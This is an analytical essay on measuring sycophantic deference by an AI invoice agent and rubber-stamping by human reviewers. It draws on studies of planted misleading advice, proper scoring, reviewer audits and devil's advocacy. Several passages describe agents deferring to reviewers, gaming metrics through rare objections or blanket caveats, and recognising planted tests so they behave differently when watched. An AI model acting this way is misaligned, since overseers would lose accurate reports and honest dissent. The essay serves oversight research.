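Many companies don't keep the records they need for even the simpler calculation. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that recognising an override means connecting a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and that working systems often don't record this connection. For example, a clerk might accept an agent's proposed payment, then correct it in another program the next day. Young proposes recording whether each piece of work went through without review, passed a review, or ended in an override, an escalation or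 abandonment. Without this record, a company can't distinguish approved work from work that nobody examined.

Young also found no published base rate for how often people override work they have delegated to an agent. Override rates for clinical decision-support software average near 90%, but those overrides are mostly doctors dismissing alerts that interrupt them. A 3% cut-off is therefore based on little more than someone's sense of what a good agent should achieve.

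A clerk can improve override accuracy by overriding only the most blatant errors and letting doubtful proposals through. To prevent this, a company also needs to know how many bad proposals the clerk approved. The clerk overrode 20 of B's 40 wrong proposals and approved the other 20. An agent can likewise protect its precision by objecting only when the evidence is overwhelming, so the company has to check at least some of the cases where the agent agreed.

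### Planting errors in the clerk's notes

Testers can avoid waiting for outcomes by planting a mistake. Where they plant it determines whether they are testing the agent or the clerk.

To test the agent, they put the error in what the person tells it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, turn existing tests of AI agents into tests of resistance to bad advice:

1. They start with a task that has a correct solution and an automatic check, such as a bug in a program with tests that must pass.
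2. Another AI agent, which can see the solution, writes a plausible but wrong suggestion.
3. They add it to the task as a confident opinion, along the lines of "I think the problem is in this file", and leave everything else unchanged.
4. They compare the agent's score with its score on the original task.

Since the task is still solvable, a lower score suggests that the agent followed the misleading suggestions. On command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 67.9% to 61.7%. The two models are only loosely comparable, because the Gemini models wrote their own misleading suggestions and a different model wrote those for Claude. But scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and test.

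In some tests, the agent also had to talk to a simulated customer. Scores fell further when the customer wanted a detailed explanation before approving a better solution. An invoice agent with high recall could have the same trouble, since a clerk who doesn't understand an objection will probably reject it.

Every suggestion in XYEval is wrong, so the test doesn't penalize an agent for ignoring all advice. The invoice office would need to include correct advice too. It could take old exceptions whose right answers an auditor has established, put a wrong note on some and a right note on others, and leave the rest blank. It could also vary the pressure in the notes, since an agent that resists "possible duplicate?" might still give in to "duplicate, as I told you yesterday". Mao and colleagues vary the pressure in their false-accusation tests, from a doubt in the agent's own notes, to a colleague's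 tentative "I think the reindex broke clients", to repeated pressure.

A test also needs many correct items. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in the evidence behind research claims. A rule-based checker found all of them, while two AI judges found about 62% and 58%. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 sound examples, but a checker with a false-alarm rate of nearly 15% would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. At that false-alarm rate, an agent reviewing the clerk's 900 correct views would make about 130 unwarranted objections.

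The same paper counts finding the planted fault separately from reaching the right verdict, because a checker can reject a faulty item for an unrelated reason. For example, an agent that holds a duplicate invoice because of its font shouldn't get credit for spotting the duplicate.

### Planting errors in the agent's proposals

To test the clerk, the company plants errors in the agent's proposals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing this for much weightier decisions than invoices. The November report, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is about AI companies that are delegating more and more of their own research to agents. It asks these companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, which might include launching a large training run or deploying a model. The companies would then mix deliberately flawed proposals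 with the agents' real ones and report the share of flawed proposals that staff override. A low share would suggest that staff are rubber-stamping.

Other fields already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' automated monitors flag. The closest evidence here is the Claude Code study, in which 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command.

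The proposed measure needs to include sound proposals, because staff who rejected everything would otherwise score 100%. It also evaluates the staff rather than the agent, so a high score wouldn't distinguish agent A from agent B.

Both kinds of planted error are less useful once the person or model recognises the test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. If planted notes have a recognisable style, an agent under selection pressure could learn to dispute those and defer to all the others. Testers can also plant only mistakes they know about. If the whole finance department misunderstands a supplier's discount terms, nobody there will know to plant that error.

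### Asking the agent for probabilities

An agent can also state how likely it thinks the clerk is to be wrong. This gives the company more information than a choice between agreeing and dissenting, and the company can score the estimates so that the agent expects its best score when it reports what it actually believes.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that an invoice is payable, and reports a probability *p*. Its expected score is

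0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what they believe.

| What the agent reports | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30%, to suit a clerk who wants to hold the invoice | 0.37 |
| 70%, its honest view | 0.21 |
| 100%, to sound decisive | 0.30 |

The rule works only if someone other than the clerk determines the outcome. Suppose the agent expects a 10% chance that the clerk will decide to pay. If the company scores the forecast against the clerk's decision, the agent's best report is 10%, whatever the delivery notes show. The agent would then be honestly forecasting the clerk's opinion, which is the information it needs to please the clerk.

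The agents in the example are easy to distinguish when we score them against the truth. A in effect says that the clerk is always right, and scores 0.10. C says that the clerk is always wrong, and scores 0.90. B scores 0.036 if it gives an 80% chance that the clerk is wrong when it thinks so and about a 2% chance otherwise, which matches its record.

An agent could also say on every case that the clerk has a 10% chance of being wrong. It would be perfectly calibrated, since the clerk is wrong 10% of the time, but it wouldn't help the company choose which cases to check. Its Brier score would be 0.09, so an agent has to score lower than that to show that its estimates are more informative than the clerk's average error rate. *PARROT* describes a similar problem in earlier research, where copying the user's view sometimes improved a model's apparent calibration.

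Forecasts let the company decide how often the agent should object. Suppose each objection costs $10 of the clerk's time, a corrected error saves $60, and the clerk accepts half of the warranted objections. When the clerk is wrong, an objection then saves $30 on average, so objecting pays off if the clerk has more than a one in three chance of being wrong. The company can change this threshold without retraining the agent.

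Bui found that models were poor at judging whether a whole software change was right, because one overlooked detail makes the change fail. They did much better when asked about the particular requirement a reviewer had challenged. An invoice agent should likewise give a probability that there were two shipments, not just a probability that its overall resolution is correct.

Even under proper scoring, an agent that chooses which cases to forecast can stick to easy ones, so the company should require a forecast on every case. Also, if a company tries a dozen agents and promotes only the best scorer, an agent that exaggerates its confidence and gets lucky can beat an honest one.

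### Grading both kinds of mistake

When responses are long and varied, an AI grader like the one in the Meta study can judge whether an agent should have agreed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a strong challenge to a valid claim "inappropriate pushback", but their main measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so Agent C would get a perfect score. A company using such a grader to decide promotions would have to report the rates of both errors.

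It would also need a very accurate grader. At the Meta grader's 92% agreement with people, the grader would mislabel about 80 responses in 1,000, twice the 40 that B got wrong. Routine invoices may be easier to grade, though. An agent can also learn to score well with a grader by adding a mild caveat to everything, which may count as a soft challenge without telling the clerk anything useful.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

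Some mistakes surface sooner than others. If a company wrongly holds a supplier's invoice, the supplier will complain within weeks, but an overpayment may go unnoticed until the annual audit. An agent that leans towards paying would therefore look excellent for most of the year. The company can correct for this by scoring only cases old enough for both kinds of mistake to have surfaced, but by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

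Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a record that would show such delays. For a random selection of AI-generated work, a company would note what kind of human review it had, what defects later emerged, how serious they were and when somebody found them. They consider this fairly hard. Later checks may miss some defects, and may be better at catching human errors than AI ones. For a scientific paper, people may not even agree on what counts as a defect. This is easier in an invoice office, where an accountant can rework a sample of last month's exceptions without waiting for the audit.

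Sometimes waiting won't show whether a dissent was right, because the outcome depends on what the company did. If the agent suggests offering a supplier early payment in return for a discount and the clerk says no, nobody will find out whether the supplier would have accepted. Judging only the dissents the company acted on also overstates the agent's precision. The clerk accepted 40 of B's dissents and all 40 were right, so B's measured precision would be 100%, although its true precision is 80%.

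For small, reversible decisions, the company could settle some disagreements at random. If it flipped a coin for each of B's 100 dissents, it would follow B in about 50 cases and be wrong in about 10 of them. It would follow the clerk in the other 50 and be wrong in about 40. The company would soon learn who was more often right when the two disagreed. Following B in only one disagreement in ten would be less disruptive, but the evidence would accumulate more slowly. Neither method provides much evidence about large or irreversible payments, which nobody should decide at random.

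### Judgment calls with no right answer

If five experienced accountants split three to two on whether to pay a long-standing supplier whose paperwork lacks a signature, it makes little sense to call either answer an error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have separate labels for contested claims, claims based on values, and personal experiences that nobody can verify, so their grader doesn't have to mark these as true or false. A company could similarly leave such cases out when it calculates precision and recall. If it treated the clerk's verdict as the right answer instead, it would again be measuring how often the agent agrees with the clerk.

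Buchan's method can still reveal deference in these cases, because it presents the same question with opposite opinions attached. On matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, the Llama model agreed with whichever side the user took about 93% of the time. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed that films are better than books, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books rather than to have been flattering the user.

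The office could give the agent the unsigned paperwork twice, once with a note from the clerk asking it to be lenient and once with a note from the clerk asking it to be strict. If the clerk has the authority to decide, an agent that follows both notes is doing its job. If the company has a rule about signatures, the agent should mention the rule both times.

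## Collecting verdicts that the agent cannot anticipate

An auditor can rework only a sample of exceptions, so most of the invoice agent's record will consist of the clerk's verdicts. The manager learns little from those verdicts if the agent has already read the clerk's opinion, or if the clerk adopts the agent's. The most direct remedy is to have the agent and the clerk each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

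### Hiding the clerk's note

Prendergast's worker stays honest as long as they don't know what the boss thinks, so the office could keep the clerk's note out of the file until the agent has recorded a proposal. A medical trial suggests that the easier option, leaving the note in the file and telling the agent to ignore it, doesn't work.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 customised to help with difficult diagnoses. Some doctors wrote down three diagnoses first and pasted them in along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its own list of possible diagnoses still included all three of the doctor's in 14 of 29 sampled cases (48%). When it hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three in only 1 of 29 matching cases (3%).

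The researchers made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and GPT-4 is an old model. A doctor's diagnosis is also reasonable to include in a list of possibilities. But a gap this large is hard to explain if the model was working independently.

The office also needs to preserve the agent's first proposal. In Wang's audit study, the models gave an estimate before anyone challenged it, yet the engagement partner's unsupported disagreement significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of twelve settings. When the models revised an estimate, they usually justified the new figure from the case materials and seldom mentioned the challenger. A log of only the final answers would therefore make deference look like independent analysis. Wang recommends logging the whole exchange, including every challenge.

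### What the agent loses

The clerk's view also contains useful information. Without it, an honest worker's expected squared error in the earlier worked example rises from 0.83 to 1. The office can recover some of the lost accuracy by showing the agent the note after its first proposal and asking for a second one, with a reason for any change. The agent is using the note well if its second proposals are more accurate on audited cases, and deferring if they only match the clerk more often.

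The office could also record the clerk's evidence separately from the clerk's conclusion. The agent would see "supplier confirmed two shipments by phone" from the start, but not "duplicate, do not pay". Wang's models responded to this kind of evidence. In 11 of the 12 settings, they conceded significantly more to management when it supported its explanation with three documents. The documents moved their estimates by 10% to 70% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. The separation won't be perfect, because a clerk who believes an invoice is a duplicate may record only the facts that support that belief.

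Wang also suggests telling agents to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence rather than a reason to revise. This would let the clerk and the agent keep talking, but Wang hasn't tested it.

### A second clerk as judge

If the author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues is right, someone other than the note's author should judge the agent's proposal. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Researchers could give the same proposals to the note's author and to a colleague who hasn't seen the note, then compare how often each approves proposals that repeat the author's mistakes.

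Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the preference for agreeable responses depends partly on who judges them and on the instructions, but their datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a separate judge.

A second clerk helps only if they don't share the first clerk's mistakes. In the earlier office example, the first clerk is wrong on 100 of 1,000 exceptions. Agent A always proposes the first clerk's view, while agent B challenges 80 of the clerk's errors, repeats the other 20 and wrongly disagrees on 20 exceptions that the clerk gets right. Suppose a second clerk, who also makes 100 errors, resolves every exception without seeing the note or the proposal, and each mismatch between their decision and the agent's proposal counts as an override. The table assumes that B's errors and the second clerk's are otherwise unrelated.

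| Mistakes the two clerks share | Overrides of A, the yes-man | Overrides of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 132 |
| 40 | 120 | 121 |
| 70 | 60 | 111 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the clerks' errors were independent, they would have about ten in common, and B would have the better record. Once they share 40, B loses that advantage. Two clerks who learned the job from the same supervisor could easily share that many.

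B also fails a 3% cut-off in every row, because a fallible person working independently often disagrees even with a good agent. An office that introduces separate judges would need to set a new threshold or compare agents with each other.

### Changing the reviewer

The office could also pick the reviewer at random after the agent has answered. An agent that has learned one clerk's habits would then benefit less from knowing them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement, which suggests that what an agent knows about its reviewer can affect how readily it agrees.

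However, they also found that earlier conversations revealing a user's personality increased inappropriate agreement even when those conversations came from a different user. An agent that reads many clerks' chats might therefore become more agreeable with everyone. Changing reviewers also doesn't correct for beliefs that the whole department shares.

The reviewer's opinion still needs to be hidden when the reviewer is an outsider. In Wang's experiment, a reviewer from another audit firm never moved the estimates significantly less than a colleague did, and in three settings moved them more.

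### Asking the clerk first

If the clerk answers before reading the agent's proposal, the office learns the clerk's independent judgment. Researchers have mainly studied this as a way to stop people from following bad advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 online participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Psychologists call such obstacles *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt a quick judgment to make people think.

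When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under forcing and 49% for people who answered the same questions without any AI, so forcing only partly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than just waiting.

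Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people must have done roughly five points worse with forcing when the AI was right. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less.

Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk (n = 373) in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

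In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they could use the AI from the start. The last two scores didn't differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI may have been less useful to the doctors who answered first because its answers leaned towards the ones they had pasted in.

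Answering first took doctors about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631). The difference became statistically significant, at 92 seconds, only after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure. Nearly everyone in both groups enjoyed using the tool. The time difference would be larger for an invoice clerk, because both groups of doctors had to write full answers, whereas a clerk might otherwise just click "approve".

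The evidence that people decide better when they answer before consulting the AI is fairly weak, but their first answers also make it possible to measure the AI's effect. Comparing the doctors' answers before and after they consulted the AI showed that their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An approval log can't show either kind of change because it doesn't record first answers.

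The clerk only needs to answer first on a sample of exceptions. If the office handles 5,000 exceptions a year and the clerk independently answers one in ten, at ten minutes each, that takes about 83 hours a year. The agent shouldn't be able to tell which exceptions are in the sample.

### Reasons and audits

If a clerk has to explain an override but can approve with one click, a busy clerk will approve. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend asking for a written reason either way, though they cite no experiment on whether this helps. The clerk may just copy the agent's reasoning, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial often did.

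Asking a question that the proposal doesn't already answer may work better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The clerk could also record which documents they opened. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For the invoice agent, a link to both delivery notes would probably help more than another paragraph of reasoning.

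Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. An accountant could rework the sampled invoices from the documents, without seeing the agent's proposal or the clerk's decision. Unlike seeded errors, this audit can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Clerks also need enough time to review properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Otherwise the clerk is likely to keep up by reading less.

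Audits can backfire if clerks worry about looking too dependent on the agent. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people with a reason to care about their image followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but the answers they chose instead were right only about 25% of the time. An auditor should therefore check overrides as well as approvals, so that a clerk can't look independent by rejecting good proposals.

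Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data in performance reviews. A clerk who expects the data to be reused this way has even more reason to try to look good.

### Who approves the promotion

The manager who sponsored the automation project benefits if the agent gets more autonomy, and a clerk with a daily target for cleared exceptions benefits from every quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who gains from an approval should be responsible for oversight, and that companies drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

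In the invoice office, the internal audit team could decide on promotions using cases it has checked itself. But auditors might get the blame for a bad promotion and no credit for a good one, which would encourage them to refuse every request. They should therefore have to justify refusals as well as promotions.

### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Some organisations try to get more disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the option the group favours. Research on this practice seems contradictory at first.

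Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award someone. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, a third person argued for a high sum. That person appeared either to believe the argument or to be making it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

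Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that sincere dissent improved both the number and the quality of the solutions people came up with. According to Varol (2018), groups with an appointed devil's advocate produced little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter.

Other studies report better results for devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decisions harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart likewise warn that the benefits of disagreement fade quickly as conflict intensifies.

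Devil's advocacy can also take more time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with dialectical inquiry, another method of introducing dissent, in 25 groups (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The devil's advocacy groups worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because an appointed advocate can be better than none and still worse than a sincere dissenter. Schwenk compared having an advocate with not having one, and looked at the quality of people's judgments. Nemeth and colleagues compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter, and looked at the number and quality of people's ideas.

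### An agent told to object

An invoice agent told to challenge every note would be the contrarian from the earlier example, and the clerk would learn nothing from its objections because it would object every time. If the agent instead records its proposal before seeing the clerk's note, any disagreement is closer to sincere dissent, because nobody asked the agent to disagree. The clerk can also question the agent's reasons. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. An agent that disagrees because it found two delivery notes can show them to the clerk.

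The office could tell the clerk that the agent reached its answer independently. This might matter because participants in the compensation experiment responded differently to identical arguments depending on whether the speaker seemed to believe them. But that experiment involved groups of people, and a clerk may not see any disagreement from software as sincere.

Giving the agent a side to argue without telling the clerk would be worse. The analysts in the coin-flip trial usually followed an agent like that, and a hidden devil's advocate could likewise talk a clerk out of a correct answer.

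For a large payment, the office could openly ask a second agent for the strongest case against the clerk's decision and leave that agent's objections out of any promotion record. Schwenk's summary gives some reason to expect this to help, if the clerk has time to read the objections.

De Dreu and Weingart also cite research showing that, all else equal, team members add more value when their recommendations are uncorrelated with their colleagues' than when they closely match them. An agent that agrees with the clerk 99% of the time may save the office many hours, but it gives the clerk very little advice.
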